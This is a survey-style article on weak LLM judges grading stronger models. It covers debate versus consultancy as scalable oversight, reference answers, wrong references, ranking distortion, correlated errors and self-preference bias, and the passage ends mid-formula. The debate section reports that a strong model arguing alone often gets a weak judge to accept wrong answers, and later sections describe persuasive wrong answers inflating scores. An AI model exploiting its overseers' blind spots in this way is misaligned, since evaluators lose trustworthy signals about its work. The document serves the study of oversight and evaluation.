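If a judge cannot find a mistake alone, another strong model might point it out. Debate, one of several proposed methods for letting weaker judges supervise stronger systems, is based on this idea. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) tested it on nine tasks in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, using models that are now old. Two copies of Gemini 1.5 Pro argued for opposite answers to a two-choice question, and a judge read the debate and picked an answer. The judges were Gemma 7B, GPT-3.5, Gemini 1.0 Pro and Gemini 1.5 Pro itself.

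Debate helped most when the debaters had information that the judge lacked. In some tasks, only the debaters could read the article that a question was about, and a tool confirmed that their quotations from it were real. All the judges except Gemma 7B did better with debate on these tasks than when answering alone. They did better still when they could read the article themselves.

The results were less encouraging when the judge and the debaters had the same information and differed only in ability, which is the usual situation for a weak judge in an evaluation. With debate, GPT-3.5 improved slightly, Gemini 1.0 Pro showed no significant change, and Gemma 7B did worse than when it answered alone. Kenton and colleagues suggest that Gemma was too weak to learn much from the arguments. Gemini 1.5 Pro also did worse with debate, but it was judging debaters as capable as itself, so its result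 is little evidence about weak judges.

Debate consistently did better than consultancy, in which a single strong model argues for one answer and the judge questions it. But the consultant had to defend the wrong answer half the time, which made consultancy easy to beat. In a more realistic version, the strong model chose which answer to defend. When it argued alone, the judge usually accepted its answer, even when it was wrong. When it faced an opponent, the judge rejected far more of its wrong answers, but also a few more of its correct ones. Asking a model to explain its answer to a weak judge is therefore risky unless another capable model can object.

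Kenton and colleagues suggested a form of debate in which both sides could support the same answer. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) tries something close to this on coding and logic problems. One strong model proposes an answer, and a critic decides in advance whether it agrees. The judge is weaker than the debaters in every pairing, and the study concludes that debate helps such judges.

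The study's main measure is macro-F1, which gives equal weight to recognising correct and incorrect answers. If 80 of 100 answers are correct and a judge passes all of them, its accuracy is 80% but its macro-F1 is only 0.44. Macro-F1 therefore keeps a judge from scoring well by always agreeing with the proposer, which is a particular danger in consultancy.

### Trained judges and newer systems

Some evaluators train a small model to judge, using answers they already know to be right or wrong. Those answers have to come from existing systems, so the judge may be less prepared for later ones. Singh, Xu and colleagues (2026) measured this in *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, using answer pairs built much like JudgeBench's. The weaker systems, mostly older, solved 17–26% of a set of competition maths problems, and the stronger systems solved 42–50%.

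The researchers trained three models as judges, each with three different methods. All nine judges were less accurate on the stronger group's answers than on the weaker group's, by 0.9 to 6.2 percentage points. The difficulty of judging the stronger group's answers probably doesn't fully explain this gap. When the researchers trained new judges on those answers, accuracy on them rose by 0.3 to 7.6 points, and eight of the nine new judges were less accurate on the weaker group's answers than on the stronger group's. Judges were generally most accurate on the kind of answer they had been trained on.

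Updated judges lost little accuracy on older systems. Their accuracy on the weaker group's answers was between 3.3 points lower and 2.1 points higher than the original judges'. Evaluators may also not need to train a new judge from scratch for every update. With the one training method the researchers tested for this, further training on newer answers reduced the loss in accuracy on stronger systems from 1.6–5.5 points to 0.4–2.9 points.

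New questions were often a bigger problem for trained judges than new systems were. Singh, Xu and colleagues compared each judge's accuracy on new answers to questions it had seen in training with its accuracy on unseen questions. Accuracy was lower on the unseen questions in 17 of 18 comparisons, by as much as 10.2 points. A trained judge that does well on one benchmark therefore needs another check before it is used on a different one, even if the systems being evaluated are the same.

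An evaluator who prompts a general-purpose model to act as judge can replace it whenever a better one appears, but the newest systems may still be ahead of any available judge. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) assessed 16 systems released between mid-2025 and mid-2026, using the strongest models of the previous half-year as judges. The study could predict the newer systems' performance about equally well with any of the top three models as judge. An evaluator can therefore choose among the top few by price or other criteria, but all three may miss the same mistakes, as with BenchDrift's swapped models.

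## How far does a reference answer make up for a weaker judge?

A reference answer lets a judge compare answers instead of solving the problem. If the reference is "3/4", the judge has to accept "0.75" and reject "3/5", which it can do without working out how to get 3/4.

Checking an answer directly is sometimes easier than comparing it with a reference. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (Chandak, Goel and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a question that asks for a network containing a loop. A judge can check the answer by looking for a loop. Working out whether two networks drawn differently are the same is harder, and a correct network may not match the reference.

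### Short answers with one correct meaning

When a question has a single short answer, giving the judge a reference answer can matter far more than the judge's size. Chandak and colleagues had Qwen2.5 7B answer the hardest problems in MATH, a set of competition problems, and used a program to check the answers. Judging with the reference answers, Qwen3 1.7B agreed with the program almost perfectly (0.97 on Scott's pi). DeepSeek V3, nearly 400 times larger, scored 0.72 without the reference answers and 0.98 with them.

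A program can already grade most answers of this kind, so the researchers also tested answers written in words. They took questions from MMLU-Pro and GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, removed the multiple choices and had four leading models answer freely. With the reference answers, even Qwen3 4B, which is far smaller than the models it graded, agreed with a human grader almost as well as a second human did. Judges without the references did much worse. In more than 80% of their errors, the strongest of these judges accepted a wrong answer.

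These results apply only to questions with one correct answer that a system can work out without seeing the choices. Selecting for such questions removed more than half of the original set and raised the share of science and maths. The human graders also worked from the reference answers, so the study shows that a small model can match answers to references as people do, but not that the references were right. Chandak and colleagues did not test whether a system could fool the judge, for example by giving several answers at once.

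Even with reference answers, small judges could not grade reliably in 2024. Thakur and colleagues gave judges reference answers to trivia questions, which are among the easiest answers to match. Only GPT-4 Turbo and two 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama came close to human graders, with a Scott's pi in the high 0.80s, compared with 0.96 for the humans. Llama 3 8B scored only 0.59, although it gave the same verdict as the humans on more than 80% of answers. The weaker judges recognised correct answers about as often as the stronger ones but accepted more wrong answers. Mistral 7B scored 0.66, barely above the 0.64 of a simple rule that passed any answer containing the text of a reference.

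### Human references and generated ones

Longer answers are harder to compare, because a response can reach the right result by faulty steps or get only part of the question right. In *No Free Labels*, Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025) collected 1,200 responses from six models to questions on maths, reasoning and finance, and had three analysts label each one. Five of the models then judged the responses, first with no reference, then with their own answer as the reference, and finally with a reference that a person had written or corrected. The table shows Cohen's kappa between each judge and the analysts.

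| Judge | Single answers: none / own / human reference | Pairs of answers: none / own / human reference |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.48 / 0.52 / 0.68 | 0.47 / 0.64 / 0.85 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.42 / 0.53 / 0.78 | 0.39 / 0.52 / 0.87 |
| Phi-4 | 0.27 / 0.47 / 0.72 | 0.45 / 0.55 / 0.77 |
| Yi 1.5 34B | 0.38 / 0.37 / 0.63 | 0.17 / 0.19 / 0.50 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.25 / 0.43 / 0.63 | 0.17 / 0.24 / 0.56 |

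Human references helped every judge, both on single answers and on pairs. Krumdick and colleagues conclude that a weak judge with good references can beat a strong judge with generated ones, citing Qwen 2.5 7B and GPT-4o. That is true for single answers, where Qwen with human references scored 0.63 and GPT-4o with its own references scored 0.52. For pairs, GPT-4o with its own references scored 0.64, higher than Qwen's 0.56 with human references. Judges given the same human references for the same pairs still differed, with kappa ranging from 0.50 to 0.87.

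Human references helped most on questions that the judge could not answer. When GPT-4o compared pairs using its own answer as the reference, its kappa was 0.78 on questions it had answered correctly and 0.14 on those it had got wrong. With human references, kappa rose to 0.86 and 0.80, respectively.

The analysts could see the human references when they labelled the responses. Giving a judge the same references would make it agree with the analysts somewhat more often even if it became no more accurate, so the gains in the table are probably a little too large.

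A person doesn't have to write the references. On questions that GPT-4o could answer, human-written references gave a kappa of 0.69, and GPT-4o's own answers, after people confirmed they were correct, gave 0.61. The difference was not statistically significant.

### The exam study

In *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence*, Lin (2026) goes further and argues that once a judge has the scoring standard, its ability stops mattering. The study used 24 open-ended questions from three Taiwanese national examinations, in subjects including Chinese, English, physics and civics. GPT-5.6 Sol first read the published exam papers and scoring guides and extracted a rubric for each question. Each rubric contained the official answer and the criteria for awarding points, where the examining board had published them.

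Two cheaper models, GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, then answered all 24 questions at three levels of reasoning effort, which controls how long a model thinks before it replies. This produced six sets of answers, to which Lin added a set of blank answers and a set of the official answers. The same six combinations of model and effort level then each graded all eight sets three times, giving 3,456 grades. As a check, two more expensive models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, graded all eight sets once at each of the three effort levels.

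Lin measured agreement with the intraclass correlation coefficient, or ICC, which is the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between the answers:

ICC = V(answers) / [V(answers) + V(judges) + V(rest)]

V(answers) is the variance due to some answers scoring higher than others, V(judges) is the variance due to some judges giving higher scores than others, and V(rest) covers everything else, such as one judge giving one particular answer an unusually high score. If the three are 9, 0 and 1, the ICC is 0.9. If the answers are more alike, so that V(answers) is only 1, but the judges disagree as much as before, the ICC falls to 0.5. A low ICC can therefore mean that the judges disagree a lot or that they score the answers similarly.

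The second case occurred in the study, where the ICC was only 0.466 on six questions for which the boards had published no criteria and mostly no official answer. The judges disagreed about as much as they did on questions with detailed criteria, but they gave all the answers nearly the same mark.

When each judge's three gradings were averaged, differences between answers explained 95.6% of the variance in scores across all the questions, and differences between judges explained 0.2%. For a single grading, the ICC was 0.922 (95% confidence interval 0.815 to 0.966). Part of this agreement is easy to achieve because the answers belong to 24 different questions, and judges could reach it just by agreeing on which questions had gone badly for everyone.

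Extra reasoning helped the models answer questions but did not help them grade answers. Luna's answers earned 0.790 of full marks at low effort and 0.934 at high effort. Raising a judge's effort changed the average mark it gave by no more than 0.006. The expensive judges differed from the cheap judges' consensus no more than the cheap judges differed from one another. Lin also found no sign that judges favoured longer answers or answers from their own model family.

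*Wrong and More Confident* (Akimitsu, 2026) reports a similar result on a test of graduate microeconomics in which the judge sees a verified answer and a worked solution. Grok 4.3 graded all the responses, and Gemini 3.1 Pro agreed with it on 97.6% of the 2,750 it regraded. Both are capable models, so this does not show that a weak one would have agreed with them.

The same is true of Lin's cheap judges, which were cheap only by the standards of 2026. They also wrote the answers they graded, so no answer in the study came from a model stronger than the judges. The results show that a cheap judge can replace an expensive one on these questions, but they provide little evidence of how well a weak judge grades a stronger system. Lin notes that the study does not establish how weak a judge can be before the finding no longer holds.

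No person graded any of the answers. The judges gave every blank answer zero and the official answers 0.990 of full marks on average, which rules out gross errors. But blank answers and copies of the key are the easiest to grade, and all twelve judges could still share a mistake about the answers in between.

### Removing the criteria, then the answer

Lin next took twelve questions with detailed criteria and removed parts of the rubric, keeping the questions and the graded answers the same. Removing the criteria but keeping the official answer made little difference. The ICC went from 0.880 to 0.888, and scores rose by 0.016 of full marks. When Lin removed the official answer too, the ICC fell to 0.628 and scores rose by 0.074.

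Judges without the official answer could still tell good answers from bad on a maths question and a civics question, which they could work out for themselves. On questions that they could check only against the official answer, the gaps between the systems shrank to roughly a third. Reasoning effort also began to matter when the official answer was missing. Luna's grades were then on average 0.143 away from the consensus under the full rubric at low effort, compared with 0.114 at high effort. This is what one would expect if judges now had to solve the questions in order to grade them.

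The result of removing the criteria alone is weaker evidence than it appears. Three of the twelve questions were essays for which the boards had published no official answer, so without the criteria the judges had nothing to mark them against. Their marks for the essays barely varied under any condition, and nobody knows whether the essays were equally good or the judges couldn't tell them apart. Lin's measure of how well the judges separated the systems is based on only five questions.

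Detailed criteria probably matter more when answers are long. *Grading Open-Text Legal Answers, from Law School Exams to Trustworthy Rubric Judges* (Nagl, 2026) reviews research on grading law exams and finds that the most effective way to bring a model's grades close to human ones is a rubric written for the specific task, which breaks the expected answer into criteria with points for each. Even human graders disagree widely when they have only a reference solution. In one German mock exam, 15 or 16 people graded each script with the solution but no points scheme, and the highest and lowest grades for a script differed by an average of 6.47 points on an 18-point scale. A long legal opinion can be partly right in many ways, and the solution doesn't specify how much each part is worth, whereas a short geography answer leaves less for the grader to decide.

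### Wrong references and missing answers

A wrong reference does more damage the more closely a judge follows it. Krumdick and colleagues checked 40 GPT-4-written references for maths and reasoning questions in MT-Bench and found 15 of them wrong or inconsistent. One question asks for the area of a triangle with corners at (0, 0), (−1, 1) and (3, 3). The reference gives zero, on the mistaken grounds that the points lie on a straight line. The area is 3, so a judge that follows this reference will mark every correct answer wrong.

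To measure the effect, the researchers wrote plausible but wrong references. On the questions that GPT-4o could answer, kappa was 0.21 with these references and 0.46 with none. References taken from unrelated questions gave 0.50, so the judges could ignore an irrelevant reference but not a plausible wrong one. In a few cases a judge noticed the error and graded the answer correctly. Evaluators can't count on this, especially with a weak judge, because the judge has to solve the question itself.

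A correct reference can also be incomplete. *The Linguistic Knowledge Benchmark* (Lelièvre, Mackintosh and colleagues, 2026) tests what models know about the features of English and Kiswahili that matter for teaching children to read. Each short-answer question has a list of accepted answers, and three judges from different companies vote on whether a response is on it. The instructions allow differences in capital letters, hyphens and spacing but no synonyms. During development, the researchers saw that for some questions many models gave the same valid synonym, which the judges marked wrong because it was not on the list. An early-literacy expert and native Kiswahili speaker later edited ten questions, mostly to add correct answers that the question-writing model had missed.

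Better judges would not have solved this problem, since the instructions required them to reject the synonyms. Comparing the judges' verdicts would not have revealed it either. All three agreed on 97.0% of the Kiswahili responses, but judges with the same incomplete list will fail the same correct answer. Lelièvre and colleagues could have let the judges accept synonyms, but then each judge would have needed to know enough Kiswahili to recognise one, and its ability would have mattered again. Looking for answers that were marked wrong but given by several systems is an easy way to find gaps in a list, though it misses any correct answer that only one system gives.

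Some questions have more correct answers than any list could include. One of LALA's logic questions asks for an example of a pattern of inference about possibility and necessity. The ideal answer uses Alice passing an exam and Bob failing it, but any other pair of events would do. A judge that looks for Alice and Bob will mark correct answers wrong, so it has to understand the logic well enough to recognize the pattern in other examples.

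The problem is especially serious in law. Under German examination law, a grader must not mark a solution wrong if it is defensible and consistently argued, even if it departs from the model solution. Nagl gives judges that rely on a reference answer a poor rating on this requirement. Rubrics can list alternative solutions, but Nagl found no study that tested whether an automatic grader gives them proper credit.

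### Judges that do not follow the reference

A judge may also ignore a reference that contradicts what it learned in training. *Judging Against the Reference* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 judges by replacing true references with false ones. Each judge was told to grade by the reference provided and was given one answer that matched the false reference and one that matched the true one. Some of the false references were plausible, while others were random names or terms of the right type, such as the name of someone who is not a footballer for a question about a goalkeeper. The table shows how far accuracy fell on SciQ, a set of science questions.

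| Judge | Random false reference | Plausible false reference |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 59.8 points | 13.2 points |
| Qwen3 30B | 49.3 points | 19.1 points |
| GPT-4o | 48.7 points | 22.0 points |
| Qwen3 30B, with reasoning | 13.8 points | 3.5 points |
| GPT-5 | 2.3 points | 1.3 points |

The most common mistake was to fail an answer that matched the false reference. Larger judges were not consistently better, and Qwen2.5 32B was more affected than the 7-billion-parameter version, perhaps because it had learned more facts that contradicted the false references. The two judges that reason before replying did much better. Asking GPT-4o to reason step by step was less useful. It helped with plausible false references, but random ones caused more trouble than before on three of the four sets of questions. A firmer instruction to follow the reference reduced GPT-4o's loss on one set from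 37.3 points to 22.5.

A judge can reasonably reject an absurd reference, and few real benchmarks contain references like these. Lee and colleagues were interested in two realistic cases: facts that have changed since the judge's training, and questions that deliberately assume something untrue. Changed facts may be less of a danger than they seem, because the judges followed false references more readily on questions about fast-changing facts.

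Evaluators who use weak judges have more reason to worry about the opposite case, in which the reference is right and the judge's belief is wrong. Lee and colleagues tested this by selecting questions that a judge had answered wrongly and having it grade responses to them, first with the true reference and then with its own wrong answer as the reference. Its accuracy was nearly the same both times. This suggests that judges mostly override references on things they know well and accept them when their own answer was closer to a guess. If so, a weak judge on a very hard test should usually follow the reference.

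*Task Matters* (2025) also found, in a small check of 50 examples, that GPT-4o leaned towards its own knowledge when given the correct answer. The paper warns that the problem may grow with stronger models, citing GPT-5.2, but its evidence for this comes from tasks other than grading. GPT-5's grading results in the table suggest the opposite.

### Why did a small judge do well on the exams and badly on LALA?

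Lin's cheap judges and LALA's Qwen3 14B all had reference answers. The cheap judges gave almost the same marks as the most expensive ones, but Qwen gave second place to a system that the human assessors had ranked eleventh. Lin compared judges only with one another, while Foster and colleagues also compared them with people. That difference can't fully explain the contrasting results, because Qwen also disagreed with GPT-5.6 Sol on identical answers.

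The judges were very different, since Luna and Sonnet 5 are recent commercial models and Qwen3 14B is a small open-weight one. Krumdick and colleagues' table shows that differences between judges can matter even when they all have the same reference. Qwen's full marks for the vinyl-record answer also look like a failure of ability, since Qwen only had to notice that the answer never mentioned the shirt.

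The questions also differed. Many of the exam questions had short official answers, and Chandak and colleagues found that even a judge with 1.7 billion parameters can match short answers. LALA asks for explanations of jokes, ambiguities and literary passages. The closest exam questions were the essays, where even the expensive judges may have been unable to tell good answers from bad. The systems in the exam study also earned 79% to 93% of full marks, so a judge that gave credit too easily would rarely have been wrong. LALA's systems averaged about 40% with the human assessors, so a lenient judge had many more chances to give undeserved credit.

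LALA's references also needed more interpretation. One question quotes a speech from *Othello* and asks how it shows Othello's jealous suspicions of Desdemona. The ideal answer is that it doesn't, because he speaks these lines before he suspects her and they express tenderness. A response that accepts the false premise could quote the same lines and discuss the same love but reach the opposite conclusion, so the judge has to understand both texts to see that they conflict. LALA's judge also had only three general criteria, whereas many of the exam questions came with their own. Some of LALA's reworded questions no longer fitted their ideal answers, a problem the exam judges never faced.

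No study has separated these causes. Most plausibly, they work together, so that a small judge can match a short answer but needs more ability as the reference leaves more to interpret. Researchers could test this by having Qwen3 14B grade the exam answers and Luna grade LALA's. If Qwen did well on the exams, its ability alone could not explain its poor results on LALA, and the questions alone could not explain those results if Luna did well on LALA. Researchers could also isolate the effect of interpretation by cutting each of LALA's ideal answers down to its essential point, such as "'number' also refers to the shirt", and checking whether Qwen still gave the vinyl record full marks.

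## How do a weak judge's errors distort scores and rankings?

A judge passes most of a system's correct answers and some of its wrong ones, and the system's score counts both. If a is the share of its answers that are really correct, then

observed pass rate = true positive rate × a + false positive rate × (1 − a)

Suppose a judge passes 96% of correct answers and 40% of the wrong answers from systems A and B. It passes 60% of system C's wrong answers because they are more persuasive.

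| System | True score | Correct answers passed, per 100 | Wrong answers passed, per 100 | Observed score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 76.8 | 8.0 | 84.8% |
| B | 90% | 86.4 | 4.0 | 90.4% |
| C | 78% | 74.9 | 13.2 | 88.1% |

A and B are 10 points apart, but the judge puts them only 5.6 points apart. When a judge makes errors at the same rates for two systems, it multiplies the gap between them by the true positive rate minus the false positive rate, which is 0.56 here, so the gap shrinks but the order stays the same. A fairly small difference in error rates between systems can reverse the order. C is two points worse than A, but the judge scores it more than three points higher, and any false positive rate above about 45% for C would have put it ahead.

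B's score is almost exactly right by coincidence. The two kinds of error cancel out when a system's true score is FPR / (1 − TPR + FPR), which is 90.9% for this judge. Weaker systems score too high and stronger ones too low. An evaluator who only compared B's score with its true score would think the judge was excellent.

A false positive rate of 40% is realistic for a small judge with no reference answer. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) set each of eight small judges to pass 80% of correct answers to GSM8K problems. The judges then passed 16–56% of the wrong ones, depending on the judge and the model answering. In *SLMJury* (2026), accepting wrong answers accounted for 60–65% of the three best small judges' errors.

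In practice, a judge's error rates can also differ between systems. Zhou and colleagues found that judges miss more of a strong system's mistakes than of a weak one's. This favors the better system and can restore some of the score gap that the judge's errors would otherwise remove. The ranking could reverse if the worse system's mistakes are more convincing, so that the judge misses more of them.

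### Why a poor grader can still rank well

A judge whose error rates are the same for every system will rank the systems correctly, given enough questions, as long as it passes correct answers more often than wrong ones. Even a judge that passes 60% of correct answers and 50% of wrong ones would do so. Small differences in error rates between systems also leave the ranking unchanged when the systems are far apart in accuracy. This is how Mistral 7B could agree only moderately with people on single answers in Thakur and colleagues' study and still rank nine systems almost as they did. But equal error rates would be extremely unlikely to move GPT-OSS 120B from eleventh place to second, as happened in LALA.

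Close comparisons fail for two reasons. The first is that the judge shrinks the gap while the random variation from the choice of questions stays about the same. With a perfect judge, an evaluator needs about 96 questions before a gap between 80% and 90% is as large as the 95% margin of error on the difference. With the judge in the table, it takes about 264. For systems at 90% and 92%, the numbers are about 1,600 and 5,000. (These figures treat the two scores as independent. Giving both systems the same questions usually reduces the number needed.)

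The second reason is that adding more questions does not correct unequal errors. If two systems are both right 90% of the time, and the judge fails 4% of one system's correct answers and 6% of the other's, their scores will differ by 1.8 points even though they are equally accurate. A judge's mistakes about correct answers matter a great deal near the top of a ranking, because the systems there give so many correct answers.

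*Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (2026) cites a study by Brocai and Becker in which judges disagreed mostly about pairs of texts of nearly equal quality. This limits the damage to a ranking as a whole, but makes the judges less reliable for a developer comparing two similarly good systems. The same paper cites a proof that bias can distort a ranking even when the judge is highly accurate.

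Search engine research has examples of both problems. In *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* (2025), language models judged the relevance of documents returned by different search systems. The larger judges generally agreed on how good the systems were, but one of the best judges found no significant difference between some pairs of strong systems that human judges could tell apart. The language model judges also ranked every search system based on a language model above certain "oracle" systems, although people had ranked the oracles higher.

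### Twenty-one judges and 541,000 judgments

Evaluators may choose a poor judge because raw agreement, the usual measure, makes all judges look better than they are. Norman and colleagues collected about 541,000 judgments from their 21 judges. On MT-Bench, the judges agreed with people on 79–85% of comparisons, but their kappas, which correct for chance agreement, were only 0.38 to 0.51. Norman and colleagues subtract kappa from raw agreement and conclude that raw agreement overstates a judge's ability by 33 to 41 points.

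Chance agreement explains only part of that difference. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best judge on this benchmark, had 84.9% agreement and a kappa of 0.511. If the three possible verdicts (first answer, second answer or tie) were equally common, two graders would agree by chance a third of the time, and 84.9% agreement would give a kappa of about 0.77. Most of the remaining difference probably comes from comparisons that people called a tie, which the percentage leaves out and kappa apparently includes. So the 33 to 41 points also reflect how badly the judges handled ties. The average difference was about 24 points on JudgeBench and about 10 on RewardBench, a set of about 3,000 pairs of preferred and rejected answers.

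Norman and colleagues also report that judges moved by up to 14 places from one benchmark to another, though their table shows Llama 3.3 70B moving 15. Eleven of the 21 judges moved at least four places, and only Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 stayed in the top four on all three benchmarks. These rankings are of the judges themselves, not the systems they graded. On MT-Bench, neighbouring judges differed by less than 0.01 in kappa on average, so a very small change in kappa could move a judge several places. On JudgeBench, kappa ranged from 0.27 to 0.88.

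The weaker judges were also less consistent on JudgeBench, where the answers are harder to tell apart, than on MT-Bench. Swapping the order of the two answers changed Llama 3.3 70B's verdict on 7.7% of MT-Bench pairs and 25.3% of JudgeBench pairs. For GPT-4o-mini, the rates were 12.7% and 38.0%. Claude Opus 4.6's rate was lower on JudgeBench, at 2.2% compared with 3.8% on MT-Bench. An evaluator who tested a weak judge only on easy pairs would therefore have little idea how it behaves on difficult ones.

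### Judges that share a system's mistakes

A judge's false positive rate can differ between systems even when their answers are equally persuasive, because the judge may share more factual errors with one system than with another. If an answer contains an error that the judge shares, the judge will mark it correct.

*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) introduced CAPA, a measure of how similar two models' mistakes are. Two accurate models often agree just because both are right, so their rate of agreement is a poor measure of this similarity. CAPA uses the formula for Cohen's kappa but defines observed agreement and chance agreement differently.

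Observed agreement is the chance that the two models would choose the same option if each chose according to the probabilities it assigns to the options. Chance agreement is what two unrelated models with the same accuracies would reach. If their accuracies are p and q and each question has k options, it is

pq + (1 − p)(1 − q) / (k − 1)

The first term covers questions both models get right, and the second those where both happen to choose the same wrong option. Two models that are each 60% accurate on four-choice questions should agree about 41% of the time. If they actually agree 60% of the time, CAPA is about 0.32, so they share more mistakes than unrelated models would.

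The researchers then had nine judges grade 39 models on 8,707 MMLU-Pro questions. Each model answered every question twice, once as multiple choice and once in free text. The researchers used the multiple-choice answers to measure each model's accuracy and its similarity to the judge. The judge marked the free-text answers right or wrong without a reference answer. Judges gave higher scores to models that were more similar to them, with an average correlation of 0.84. Accuracy explains some of this correlation, since capable judges resemble other capable models. After the researchers controlled for accuracy, the correlations were between 0.35 and 0.65. The correlation was lowest when Llama 3.3 70B was the judge, and most of the smaller judges were near the top of the range.

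In one case, shared mistakes appear to have reversed a ranking, as persuasive answers did for system C. Qwen2.5 72B judged Qwen2.5 7B to be right 71% of the time and Llama 3.1 70B to be right 67% of the time. On the multiple-choice version of the questions, Qwen2.5 7B had scored 41% and Llama 51%. If both models were as accurate in free text, and the judge accepted 96% of each model's correct answers, it must have accepted about 54% of Qwen2.5 7B's wrong answers and 37% of Llama's. The real rates may differ, because questions without choices are usually harder. Goel and colleagues also note that their results are correlations and don't prove that similarity causes the higher scores.

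*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) uses a simpler measure, which is how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. Among 71 models on one leaderboard, the wrong answers matched 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time for random choices. Among 349 models on another leaderboard, with more choices per question, they matched 42% of the time, compared with about 13% for random choices. Some matching above chance is expected, because some wrong options are more plausible than others. But more accurate models matched more often, even when different companies had made them, and Goel and colleagues found the same in a separate comparison of 130 models.

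Kim and colleagues used one model's answers as the answer key for all the others, which is how a judge grades if it solves each question and passes only answers that match its own. The judges scored less accurate models too high, especially those from the same company, and more accurate models too low. For example, if a judge solves 70% of the questions, a system that answers every question correctly would score only 70%, while a copy of the judge would score 100%. A weaker judge that works this way cannot recognise a better system, and adding more questions will not help.

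### Do judges prefer their own answers?

Many studies report that judges favour their own output. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, had eight current models answer 620 questions that doctors had asked in the course of their work. Each model then ranked all eight answers without being told who had written them. To separate bias from quality, the researchers compared ranks for the same answer:

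rank bias = average rank from the other seven judges − rank from the answer's own model

The judges favoured their own answers by an average of 1.22 places in the rankings. All eight showed this bias, including some whose answers the other judges ranked among the worst. Telling the judges which model had written each answer reduced the bias slightly. The bias was about half as large in simulated conversations with patients.

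No doctor ranked the answers, so the study cannot show whether a judge that disagreed with the other seven was right. If a model is wrong about a treatment, it will probably include the mistake in its answer and then rate it favourably as a judge. This would look like favouritism, although the model would rate the same mistake just as favourably in another model's answer.

*Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) uses tasks on which a program can check the verdict. Its main measure is a judge's false positive rate on its own failed outputs divided by its false positive rate on those of unrelated models. This ratio directly measures the kind of inequality that lifted system C. When judges had to say whether a program would pass a particular test, the ratio was 1.0 for Gemma 3 27B, 1.8 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 20 for GPT-5.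 GPT-5's ratio is less alarming than it looks, because GPT-5 was right about 97% of the tests. It must therefore have passed few wrong programs from other models, and dividing by a small rate gives a large ratio. On a test of following simple instructions, most ratios were above 1, but only two of the 12 were clearly above it.

Pombal and colleagues also examined HealthBench, a test of medical advice, where self-preference changed scores by up to 10 points. GPT-5 scored its own answers about 4 points higher than a panel of judges did. The panel was again the standard of comparison, so these figures depend on other models' judgments. Llama 4 Maverick graded its own answers more harshly than those of other models.

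Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) argue in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* that much of what researchers call self-preference is poor judging. A judge's own answer is wrong mostly on questions that are hard for it, and on those questions it has trouble recognising any wrong answer. To control for this, they took each question on which a judge's own answer was wrong, or worse than the competing one, replaced that answer with another model's failed answer to the same question, and had the judge compare again. They counted as self-preference only the extra support the judge gave its own answer over the replacement.

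When the researchers applied this control to four earlier studies, about half of the results lost statistical significance. On a reading test, Llama 3.1 8B gave its own wrong answers an average probability of 33.5% of being better than a correct one. But it gave other models' wrong answers a probability 7.6 points higher, so it showed no bias towards itself. On a set of open-ended requests, however, Gemma 2 9B still favoured its own inferior answers by 22.9 points.

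Two other results also suggest little self-preference. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) tested ten recent judges and found no significant self-preference after accounting for quality, although the judges rated items that models had selected rather than text that models had written. In Lin's exam study, where the judges had official answers, GPT-5.6 Luna gave its own answers 0.874 of full marks and Claude Sonnet 5's answers 0.886. The graded systems included only one model from each family, so this result does not rule out a family bias in general.

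If a judge overrates its own answers because they are its own, an equally able judge from another company will fix the problem. But if it overrates them because it cannot recognise mistakes on hard questions, the evaluator needs a better judge or a reference answer.

### A stronger relative or a weaker outsider?

An evaluator may have to choose between a strong judge that is related to one of the systems being compared and a weaker judge that is related to neither. Suppose system A is right 80% of the time and system B 78%. The strong judge passes 96% of both systems' correct answers. It passes 20% of A's wrong answers but 35% of B's, because B is from the judge's own model family. The weak judge passes 90% of correct answers and 40% of wrong answers for both systems.

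| | True score | Strong judge, related to B | Weak judge, unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 80% | 80.8% | 80.0% |
| System B | 78% | 82.6% | 79.0% |

The weak judge makes more mistakes about both systems, but it ranks them correctly and the strong judge doesn't. If B's true score were 70%, both judges would rank them correctly. If the strong judge were related to neither system and passed 20% of the wrong answers from both, it would understate the true gap by only about a quarter, while the weak judge would understate it by half. A weaker, unrelated judge can therefore be the better choice, but mainly for close comparisons that involve a system related to the stronger judge.

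Family bias seems large enough to matter in such comparisons. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) had judges from four open-weight families compare answers from the same four families, with no judge grading its own output. They measured how much more support a family's answers got from the related judge than from the other three, which controls for the quality of the answers. Comparing a judge's support for its own family with its support for the others made Qwen look heavily biased and Yi almost unbiased, mostly because Qwen's answers were better. With the control, the bias was 3.4 percentage points for Llama, 7.6 for Qwen and Yi, and 8.4 for Gemma. The average, 6.7 points, is larger than eight of the nine gaps between neighbours in the top ten of AlpacaEval 2.0, a popular leaderboard. But these were older and rather poor judges, which picked a different winner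 in 55% of pairs when the order of the answers changed, and the size of the bias may be different in better judges.

A judge from another company is also less independent than it seems. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families decide whether one sentence followed from another, and compared their verdicts with the majority view of 100 people. If φ is the average correlation between two judges' errors, then k judges are worth

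k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

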